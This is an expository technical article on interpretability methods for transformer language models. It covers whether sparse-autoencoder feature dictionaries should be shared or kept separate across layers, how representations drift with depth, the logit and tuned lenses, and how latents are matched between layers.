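# Shared or separate feature dictionaries across the layers of a neural network

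## What it means for two layers to share features

A feature dictionary is a learned set of directions that researchers use to break down a neural network's internal activity. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and revises that vector at every layer. Particular directions in the space of these vectors often have a clear meaning, while the individual numbers rarely do. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) mentions "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" among the early finds. Researchers learn such directions from large samples of activations and then describe each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them.

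Most dictionaries cover a single layer, but a large model has dozens of layers. To follow a property of the text through the network, a researcher can fit a separate dictionary to each layer, make all layers use the same directions, or let one dictionary entry have a different direction at each layer. This choice determines what counts as the same feature at two depths, so it affects how many features the network appears to have and where it appears to compute them.

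### The residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), keeps one vector for each token position, and updates the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one position to another, and the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, applies the same nonlinear function at every position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

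$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial vector for the token. This running sum is the residual stream. In the vocabulary of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by addition, so whatever one layer writes stays in place until a later layer cancels it. They saw hints of such cancelling: some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, which would erase the very thing the neuron detects. *Talking Heads* traces information that does persist. In GPT-2, it locates small subspaces of the stream,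 one of them three-dimensional, that some layers write to and later layers read.

Addition also makes it meaningful to compare directions at different depths. The coordinate axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so an engineer could rotate the whole stream and every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behaviour. But the rotation has to be the same at every layer, because all the layers add into one sum, so it preserves the angle between a direction at layer 1 and a direction at layer 2. In a network without that sum, the engineer could rotate layer 2 alone and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, which would make the angle meaningless. The shared coordinates are a good reason to try one dictionary for all layers, but they don't guarantee that it will work, since a later layer can still move a property to a different direction.

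### Features as directions

A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction in activation space, and the feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore write a set of active features as a sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

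A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to represent far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do this by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, networks of this kind stored more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between them. Five directions equally spaced around a plane lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 looks like a strength of about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse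 Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, treat this rarity as a necessary condition for superposition.

Neither hypothesis holds everywhere. Barez and colleagues list representations that no single direction captures, and point out that a neuron can respond to several unrelated things even when there are no more features than neurons. They regard linearity as a useful approximation, and every dictionary method discussed below relies on it.

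### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few unknown directions, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. Older methods of dictionary learning solve a small optimisation problem for every vector to find its coefficients. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains an encoder to predict them in one step, which makes very large dictionaries practical: Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4. For an activation vector $x$, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the general form

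$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one latent, a unit of the learned dictionary. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is that latent's encoder vector, the direction that detects it. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector $d_i$, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be equal, while the general form lets them differ. A latent may or may not correspond to a feature of the network, so the two words need to stay apart, although much of the literature calls both of them features. (Peng and colleagues use "feature" for the unit and "concept" for the property.)

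Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. Its raw size depends on the length of the vectors, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always guessing the mean activation. This scaling matters more when one SAE covers several layers, as in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* by Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024). In the models they studied, the vectors grow longer with depth, so an unscaled error would give more weight to the layers with the longest vectors. They use the fraction of variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained.

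The second term keeps the code sparse. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. L0 changes in jumps and gives no gradient for training, so early SAEs combined the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, with a penalty on the L1 norm, the sum of the activations. This penalty makes every active latent too weak. For one latent with a decoder vector of length 1 and a feature of true strength $a$, minimising $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. An SAE can also lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate. Researchers prevent this by fixing the decoder vectors at length 1 or by weighting each activation by the length of its decoder vector.

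TopK and JumpReLU separate the decision about which latents are active from the estimate of how active they are. Suppose the encoder produces the values 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5 before $\sigma$ acts on them, and only the first latent's feature is really present. ReLU keeps three latents. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes the two false alarms but reduces the correct value to 1.7. TopK with $k=1$ keeps the largest value, 2.0, and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$,

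$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and with $\theta = 0.5$ it also returns 2.0 alone. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds against L0 itself. The loss on a single vector is flat in $\theta$ except at jumps, but the average loss over many vectors is smooth, and they estimate its slope from the values that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. BatchTopK is a looser version of TopK: it keeps the $Bk$ largest values in a batch of $B$ vectors, so some tokens get more latents than others.

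TopK fixes L0, the number of active latents, in advance, whereas the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE depends on the thresholds it learns. In an experiment in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), noise added before the thresholds reduced L0 to 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings, against a target of 256. A code with 122 active latents reconstructs worse than one with 270, whichever latents it keeps, so reconstruction errors are comparable only at similar L0. With several layers, L0 also depends on how active latents are counted. A feature that persists through 18 layers adds 18 to the total L0 of 18 separate SAEs, but only 1 to the L0 of a code with a single activation for all layers.

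Good scores on error and L0 do not prove that the latents match the network's features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per vector could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space, yet reveal no structure. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the latents stay the same when an SAE is retrained on the same data with a different random seed. Some of the disagreement between SAEs at layers 5 and 6 will therefore come from training rather than depth.

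### What "the same feature" can mean

The most literal kind of sharing uses the same directions at every layer. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted one dictionary to the outputs of all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. They argued that every layer's output contains what the lower layers wrote, because skip connections carry the stream past each layer. The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues also uses one dictionary for all layers, but with an encoder. It treats the vector from each layer as a separate training example, so a latent can be active at layer 3, inactive at layer 4 and active again at layer 5, always along the same direction.

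In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give each crosscoder latent a single activation per token, shared by all layers, and a separate decoder vector for each layer. The latent's direction can therefore change between layers, but its activation on a given token cannot. This is the reverse of using one dictionary at every layer, which fixes each latent's direction and lets its activation vary.

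A third arrangement lets a latent read from one layer and write to that layer and later ones. Lindsey and colleagues motivate it with a hypothetical network in which features 1 and 2 exist across five layers and jointly produce feature 3, which exists in the last three. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents to describe this network. Most would be copies, and most connections between them would show only that a feature persists. The same network could be described with three latents and two connections. Cross-layer transcoders, which predict MLP outputs, also read from one layer and write to many.

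These designs rely on two tests for whether a feature at one layer is the same as a feature at another. The directional test compares the directions of the two features, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The activation test checks whether the two fire on the same inputs. Lindsey and colleagues contrast their work with that of Yun and colleagues in these terms. A single dictionary has the directional test built in, while a crosscoder has the activation test built in. A latent that reads at one layer and writes to many also relies on the activation test, but it adds the stronger assumption that activity at the reading layer accounts for what the latent contributes at later layers.

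The directional and activation tests give different results on real examples. One entry in the dictionary of Yun and colleagues responds at layer 0 to the word "left" in any sense. At layer 2 most of its strongest examples are the verb, as in leaving a place, and by layer 4 all of them are. At layer 4 the entry's activation alone separates the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a version of BERT trained for the task. Another entry responds strongly at layer 8 to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)", but at layers 4 and 6 simply to brackets and numbers. By the directional test, each entry is one feature that the network gradually refines. By the activation test, the early and late versions are different features because they fire on different text. Both descriptions fit the data, and the better choice depends on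 the researcher's purpose. The first suits someone tracing how BERT resolves an ambiguous word. For a monitor that has to detect the verb, it would be a mistake to treat layers 0 and 4 as interchangeable, because at layer 0 the entry also responds to other senses of "left".

### Three cases in two dimensions

Small examples make it possible to know the right answer in advance. Let the stream have two dimensions and the network two layers.

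In case (a), one feature, A, points along (1, 0) at layer 1 and along (0.5, 0.866) at layer 2. The two directions are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5.

In case (b), the direction (1, 0) represents A at layer 1 and an unrelated feature B at layer 2. This can happen if layer 2 erases A and reuses its direction for B.

In case (c), A at layer 1 always causes B at layer 2, and B has no other cause in the sample, so the two always fire together. A points along (1, 0). Layer 2 erases A and writes B with the same strength along (0.5, 0.866).

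The table gives the solution each method reaches if it reconstructs both layers perfectly with as few latents as possible. "Joint code" means that each latent has one activation per token, shared by both layers, and a direction for each layer.

| Case | In the network | Single dictionary | Separate dictionaries | Joint code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | One feature that turns | Two latents, one active at each layer | One latent per layer: cosine 0.5, same tokens | One latent with two directions |
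| (b) | Two unrelated features | One latent, active at both layers | One latent per layer: cosine 1, different tokens | Two latents, each written at one layer |
| (c) | Two features, cause and effect | Two latents, one active at each layer | One latent per layer: cosine 0.5, same tokens | One latent with two directions |

The single dictionary fails on case (a). If A has strength 2, the vectors are (2, 0) at layer 1 and (1, 1.73) at layer 2. A dictionary that contained only the direction (1, 0) would recover just the (1, 0) part of the second vector and miss three quarters of its squared length. Training therefore adds a latent along (0.5, 0.866). The error is then zero and only one latent is active at each layer, which is ideal by both measures, but nothing connects the two latents. A researcher would conclude that A stops after layer 1 and that something new begins. Lawson and colleagues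 found that latents in their multi-layer SAEs are often active at only one layer for a given token. Either turning directions or features that really are short-lived would produce that pattern. One rotation of layer 2 would repair the dictionary if every feature turned by the same 60 degrees, but no single rotation can if different features turn by different angles.

In case (b) the single dictionary makes the opposite error and merges two unrelated features into one latent. Examples pooled from both layers would make the latent appear to respond to both features. The more dangerous mistake is to label the latent "A" after inspecting layer 1 and then trust that label at layer 2, where the latent detects B. A joint code avoids this because a single activation cannot follow A at layer 1 and B at layer 2 when they occur on different tokens.

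Separate dictionaries find the correct direction at each layer in all three cases, but they don't show which latents belong together, so the researcher has to match them using one of the two tests. Matching by cosine accepts the false pair in case (b), where the cosine is 1. In case (a) the result depends on the threshold. A cosine of 0.5 is unremarkable in two dimensions, but two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude, so a strict threshold there would reject a pair that is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Matching by activation gets (a) and (b) right but wrongly joins A to B in case (c).

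Case (c) is the hard one because its activations are identical to those of case (a), so any method that uses only those activations must produce the same result for both. The single dictionary produces two latents, which is correct only in (c), while the joint code produces one, which is correct only in (a). Neither more data of the same kind nor a lower reconstruction error would distinguish the two cases.

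Other inputs could help show whether layer 2 relays feature A along a new direction or computes a new feature B from it. Suppose A is the name "Eiffel" and B is the topic of Paris, in a sample where Paris only comes up through the tower. Text about the Louvre would activate B without A, and the joint latent would no longer fit. The weights of layer 2 might also settle the question, if they map several different inputs onto B's direction. Lindsey and colleagues suspect from their measurements that MLP layers often relay features along new directions.

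The error in case (c) matters most when we want to explain how a model reached its output. A latent that reads A at layer 1 and writes B's direction at layer 2 merges two steps into one, so a diagram built from such latents would show no computation at layer 2. Lindsey and colleagues, who proposed the design because it simplifies these diagrams, warned in the same note that its causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

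## How far representations move from layer to layer

Whether one dictionary can serve every layer depends on how often real features change direction between layers, as A does in case (a), and how often they fade or are replaced by others. Researchers can measure some of this before fitting any dictionary, from the activation vectors and from directions estimated separately at each layer.

### Growth and erasure

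Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer writes persists until another cancels it, but its share of the sum can shrink. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the vectors grow about 4.5% longer per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in all. Attention and the MLP both normalise the vector before they use it, so a component that layer 5 writes, and no later layer adds to, has about a fifth of its original strength in the normalised vector at layer 41. In a dictionary fitted to normalised vectors, a strength of 2 would fall to about 0.4, and a latent with a threshold of 0.5 would not activate even though no layer had erased the feature.

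This growth may partly replace deletion. To cancel a feature exactly, a layer has to write the feature's negative at the right length, which is hard because the layer's input has been rescaled. It is easier to write new content slightly larger, which makes the old content a smaller share of the total.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for erasure in Llama 3.1 70B by measuring the cosine between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to, using ten maths word problems. A cosine near 0 suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative cosine suggests that it removes existing content, and a positive cosine suggests that it strengthens existing content. After the first few layers, the rest of the first half mostly erases. The sign flips around the middle, and the second half mostly strengthens. The outputs also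 become much smaller relative to the stream at that point, and grow again only in the last few layers. The first half of the model does most of the rewriting by this measure, but the measure is coarse. If a layer erases one feature and writes another, the cosine does not show the new one.

### Why similar vectors can hide moving features

A simpler measurement compares the whole vector before and after a layer. Lawson and colleagues did this for the Pythia models, a family of language models that differ mainly in size, after subtracting each layer's mean vector to control for the growth of the vectors with depth. Adjacent layers were fairly similar, and more so in the larger models. This is encouraging for a shared dictionary, but it gives little information about any single feature.

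Suppose 20 perpendicular features are active, each with strength 1. The next layer erases one of them and writes it again along a new perpendicular direction. The dot product of the two vectors is 19 and each has length $\sqrt{20}$, so

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) = \frac{19}{\sqrt{20}\,\sqrt{20}} = 0.95.$$

If a vector is the sum of 20 orthogonal features of equal strength, and a layer moves one of them to a new direction orthogonal to all 20, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still 0.95. The cosine is even higher when the feature that moves is weak compared with the rest. With one feature of strength 1 that moves in this way and one of strength 10 that stays put, it is $100/101$, or 0.99. Cosine similarity can also overstate movement. If a layer leaves all 20 original features in place and adds 20 new orthogonal ones of the same strength, the cosine falls to $20/\sqrt{20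 \cdot 40} = 0.71$.

Addition by itself also produces a good deal of similarity. If every layer adds an update of the same size, perpendicular to all earlier ones, layers 20 and 21 have a cosine of $\sqrt{20/21} = 0.98$. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, turn this observation into a baseline for a whole network. For a network of $L$ layers, their effective depth can be written as

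$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{L + 2\sum_{\ell<m} s_{\ell m}},$$

where $s_{\ell m}$ is the similarity of layers $\ell$ and $m$, and the sum covers every pair of layers. The result is $L$ if the layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. They measure similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of inputs. With uncorrelated updates, the CKA of layers $\ell$ and $m$, where $\ell < m$, is $\ell/m$. The sum then comes to $L(L-1)/4$, the denominator becomes $L(L+1)/2$, and $D_{\text{eff}} = 2L/(L+1)$. So even a network whose layers all write something different has an effective depth below 2.

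Fifteen of the sixteen models tested fell below this baseline, by 20 to 44%, largely because real updates are correlated. This doesn't show that directions stay fixed, because CKA ignores rotations. If a layer rotated the whole stream by 60 degrees, CKA would still be 1 even though every feature had turned. The same caution applies to the Procrustes similarity above 0.99 between adjacent layers that Gahtan and colleagues cite from earlier work, because Procrustes methods find the best rotation before measuring the difference that remains.

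Very large activations distort all these averages. Early MLP layers in many models write huge values into a few dimensions at a few token positions, which attention heads then attend to by default. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction holds 97% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2, 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 70% in Gemma-2-9B. For a token with such huge values, the cosine between two middle layers will be close to 1 however much the rest of the vector changes. Leaving out the first token position reduces that direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share is still 99.7%.

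A dominant direction distorts reconstruction scores in the same way. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the reported error understates the error outside it by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$. Since $w_1$ differs between layers, SAEs at two layers can have equal scores but very different errors outside the dominant direction.

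### The logit lens and the tuned lens

At the last layer, a transformer turns its vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary by normalising it and multiplying by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer,

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U,$$

as if all the remaining layers added nothing. If directions kept their meaning throughout the network, this would show how the prediction forms. It works reasonably well on GPT-2. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it fails on several other models. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked word in more than half the layers is often the input token itself. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the average predictions at most layers differ from the final ones by 4 to 5 bits, a very large bias: the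 smallest Pythia model they compared differs from the largest by 0.0068 bits.

They give two reasons. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and the logit lens leaves it out. The representation may also change with depth. In Pythia 12B, once they removed two outlier dimensions, the covariance of the activations drifted smoothly as layers grew further apart. Their tuned lens therefore learns an offset $b_\ell$ and a matrix $A_\ell$ for each layer:

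$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training keeps the model frozen, starts from the identity map, and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the lens's predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts text much better than the logit lens in every model family tested. A map trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with a small loss of accuracy, and the loss is smaller where the layers' covariances are more similar (rank correlation −0.78).

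The training objective rewards predicting the final answer by any linear route, so $A_\ell$ need not be a change of basis between layers that store the same features in different coordinates. In case (c), where "Eiffel" at layer 1 causes "Paris" at layer 2, the best $A_1$ would map the direction for "Eiffel" straight to the output "Paris", and the lens would output "Paris" one layer before the network computes it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) recounts a similar criticism, that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step.

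*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) replaces the trained map with an average derivative. Its Jacobian lens measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ shifts the final vector at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. It gives readable words at many layers where the logit lens doesn't, although its output for the first third of the network is mostly noise. Like the trained map, it combines a change of coordinates with the average effect of the later layers' computation. The lenses make it hard to argue that every layer uses the output layer's directions, but they can't show whether a feature changed direction or the network used it to compute a different feature.

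### Following a concept through the layers

A more direct approach picks a concept and estimates its direction separately at every layer. The usual estimate is the mean activation on texts that express the concept minus the mean on texts that don't. Henry (2026) did this for 17 concepts in 29 models in *Geometric Evolution Maps*. For each concept, Henry divided the network into segments at the layers where the two kinds of text are hardest to tell apart, then compared the directions at the start and end of the main segment. The average cosine was 0.285. Estimation noise alone would have given about 0.97, so the change is real. Over the single step after a segment ends, the average cosine was 0.83. Henry first described that step as the point where a direction settles, but found in the revised paper that it offers no advantage over other layers at similar depth.

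Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tracked 201 mathematical concepts across the layers of four models. A concept's directions at adjacent layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, which decayed over about ten layers. Vectors built from randomly chosen texts drifted at the same rate, so the drift affects the whole residual stream and is not specific to these concepts. The concepts hardly moved relative to one another, and their pairwise similarities correlated at 0.98 or more from one layer to another.

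That pattern suggests that the concepts turn together. To test this, Gangloff fitted one near-rotation between two layers on three quarters of the concepts and applied it to the rest. Four layers apart, the predicted directions had a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91 with the measured ones, against 0.58 to 0.79 without the rotation. If every feature turned alike, one rotation per layer would repair the single dictionary. The fit may look better than it is, because the vectors at both layers come from the same texts and their sampling noise carries over. But noise also limits how high the cosine of any single concept can go.

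Work on steering, where researchers add a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour, supports the same conclusion. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that two directions compared at the same layer keep their relation to each other, while both rotate with depth. Averaging each direction over the layers before comparing them destroys that relation. One exception was the direction for a risk-taking persona, which kept a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 with itself across 14 to 16 layers.

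Researchers can test how much drift matters in practice by training a linear probe, a direction that predicts some property from activations, at one layer and applying it at another. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports this test for probes that predict a model's preferences. Probes from layers 29 to 59 had cosine similarities of at least 0.5 with one another and were nearly perpendicular to those from layers 2 to 17. A probe trained at any layer from 26 onwards predicted well throughout that range, but probes transferred poorly between the early and late layers.

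So a probe can work at a cosine not far above 0.5, but a dictionary can't, because it has to reconstruct the vector as well as detect the feature. As in case (a), a decoder vector at a cosine of 0.5 misses three quarters of the feature's squared length. Good probe transfer is therefore weak evidence that one decoder vector would suffice.

### When the rotation depends on the prompt

A fixed rotation per layer can't correct every kind of drift. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared the direction that separates true from false statements when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was told to answer honestly and when it was told to lie. The two directions were parallel in early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite in later ones. The same happened when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint.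 When the researchers copied the average outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads from lying runs into honest ones, both the answers and the directions shifted, which suggests a common cause.

It is not certain that any feature turns here. Suppose the model has one fixed direction for whether the statement is true and another, perpendicular to it, for the answer it is about to give. Let $t$ and $a$ be their strengths. The difference between true and false statements is $(t, a)$ under honest instructions and $(t, -a)$ under instructions to lie, so the cosine between them is

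$$\frac{t^2 - a^2}{t^2 + a^2}.$$

It starts at 1 when the answer is still absent, passes 0 when the two are equally strong, and approaches −1 as the answer comes to dominate. Two fixed directions would therefore reproduce the measured pattern. The same doubt applies to Henry's and Gangloff's figures, since a difference of means combines everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts, and separating these components requires a dictionary. If their relative strengths change with depth, the direction of the difference changes even when the direction of each component stays the same.

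### Stages of depth

Representations also seem to drift unevenly across layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. Swapping did less damage than deleting. Since a swapped layer receives the vector its neighbour would normally receive, the middle layers must use largely compatible directions. But deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the output, as did swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models.

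From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages. The first layers join tokens into words and names. The next stage, up to about the middle, builds features from context. After that, the MLPs turn those features into candidate next words, and the final layers suppress features that are no longer useful. The boundaries are fuzzy, and the stages can overlap. Still, Gangloff's cosines also fall into blocks, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth, and Csordás and colleagues found that the change from erasing to strengthening happens near the middle. A dictionary shared within one of these blocks should have less drift to cover than one shared by the whole network.

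### Models with several residual streams

Some newer designs no longer have a single running sum. Hyper-Connections keep $n$ parallel streams, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X_\ell$, and update them by

$$X_{\ell+1} = H^{\text{res}}_\ell X_\ell + \left(H^{\text{post}}_\ell\right)^{\!\top} F_\ell\!\left(H^{\text{pre}}_\ell X_\ell\right).$$

Here $F_\ell$ is the layer's usual computation, $H^{\text{pre}}_\ell$ and $H^{\text{post}}_\ell$ set how much the layer reads from and writes to each stream, and $H^{\text{res}}_\ell$ mixes the streams. The mixing takes weighted sums of whole streams, so it doesn't rotate a direction within the vector space. But it can move a feature from one stream to another, so a researcher has to track both the feature's direction and its stream.

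In practice, models may make little use of this freedom. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, studied small language models with four streams and found that, after the earliest layers, the mixing often leaves each stream almost unchanged. The medium-sized model's predictions barely changed when most of its mixing matrices were fixed to have no effect. One stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote. Sparse dictionaries fitted jointly to the four streams also placed most features in that stream from layer 4 onwards. Treating these models as if they had one residual stream is therefore a fair approximation. It may be less accurate for variants that start the streams at slightly different scales, a change that reduced the imbalance and improved predictions.

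## Separate dictionaries matched after training

Researchers usually ignore drift during training and fit one SAE to each layer, so each dictionary finds the directions that suit its own layer. Public collections such as Gemma Scope, which has separate SAEs for every layer and sublayer of the Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope, which has 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, work this way. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such collections are expensive to train and often learn redundant features.

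Training a separate SAE on each layer does not assume that features persist between layers. A feature can change direction, weaken or disappear from one layer to the next without making either SAE inaccurate. But an SAE's latents have no natural order. Reordering the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way leaves the output unchanged, so latent 500 at layer 4 may be unrelated to latent 500 at layer 5. After training, researchers therefore still have to work out which latents correspond.

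### Matching as an assignment problem

SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced in *Mechanistic Permutability*, does this from the weights alone, without running any text through the model. Suppose two SAEs have $F$ latents each, with decoder vectors $a_i$ at the first layer and $b_j$ at the second. The method looks for the permutation $\pi$ that makes the total squared distance between partners as small as possible:

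$$\min_\pi \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert a_i - b_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 = \min_\pi \sum_{i=1}^{F} \left( \lVert a_i \rVert^2 + \lVert b_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 - 2\, a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)} \right).$$

The squared lengths add up to the same total for every permutation, so the task is to maximise the sum of the dot products. If all the vectors have length 1, the dot products are cosines. There are $F!$ permutations, too many to try when $F$ is 16,000, but this is a linear assignment problem, and standard solvers such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best permutation. The main experiments used encoder and decoder weights together. Decoder weights alone did about as well, and encoder weights alone did much worse.

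Three latents are few enough to match by hand. Suppose the decoder vectors are unit vectors in a plane, at the angles shown in the table. The table entries are cosines.

| | $b_1$ (20°) | $b_2$ (70°) | $b_3$ (130°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ (0°) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.64 |
| $a_2$ (30°) | 0.98 | 0.77 | −0.17 |
| $a_3$ (120°) | −0.17 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

The best of the six possible permutations matches $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_2$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$. Its cosines sum to 2.69, so the total squared distance is $6 - 2 \times 2.69 = 0.62$. The nearest neighbour of $a_2$ is $b_1$, 10 degrees away, but matching them would leave $a_1$ with $b_2$, at a cosine of 0.34, and reduce the sum to 2.3.

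The solver's answer is correct if $a_1$ turned by 20 degrees and $a_2$ by 40. But if the second layer merged $a_1$ and $a_2$ into $b_1$ and computed $b_2$ from scratch, $a_2$ and $b_2$ are paired only because the solver must give every latent exactly one partner.

### Folding the thresholds into the weights

Decoder vectors in the Gemma Scope SAEs have similar lengths at every layer, while the activations they describe grow with depth. Balagansky and colleagues noticed that the JumpReLU thresholds grow along with the activations, and proposed moving them into the weights. For a latent with encoder vector $w$, encoder bias $b$, decoder vector $d$ and threshold $\theta$, parameter folding sets

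$$w' = w/\theta, \qquad b' = b/\theta, \qquad d' = \theta d, \qquad \theta' = 1.$$

Folding leaves the SAE's output the same. For example, with a threshold of 2 and an encoder value of 3, the latent contributes $3d$ before folding. After folding, the encoder value is 1.5, which is above the new threshold of 1, and the contribution is $1.5 \times 2d = 3d$. The length of the decoder vector now reflects the original threshold that the encoder value had to exceed for the latent to activate.

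This can change the matching. With thresholds $\theta_i$ at the first layer and $\phi_j$ at the second, the solver maximises $\sum_i \theta_i \phi_{\pi(i)} \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})$. In the three-latent example, let $a_2$ and $b_1$ have thresholds of 2 and all the others 1. The pair $a_2$–$b_1$ then counts four times as much as before, and the permutation that contains it wins by 5.3 to 4.4. But if every threshold at the second layer doubles, every total doubles too and the winner stays the same. For decoder vectors, then, folding corrects for differences between latents of the same layer, and does nothing about the overall growth with depth that motivated it. (When the encoder is included, growth does have an effect: it shifts weight from the encoder to the decoder.)

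A later experiment by some of the same researchers supports this. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) matched layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B and found that folding had almost no effect on the quality of the permutations, except when they included the encoder bias. Folding did help when they fed activations from one layer's encoder into the other layer's decoder, which requires the scales to match.

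### What the Gemma 2 tests found

In Balagansky and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2, folded matching gave a lower mean squared error than unfolded matching, but they computed the error on folded weights, which is the quantity that folded matching minimises. Two other comparisons are stronger evidence for folding. A language model read the published descriptions of two matched latents and labelled their meanings "SAME", "MAYBE" or "DIFFERENT", and folding produced more favourable labels. Folding also raised the matching score, the probability that two matched latents activate together. Pairs that were close in weight space tended to get the label "SAME", so the distance is informative about meaning.

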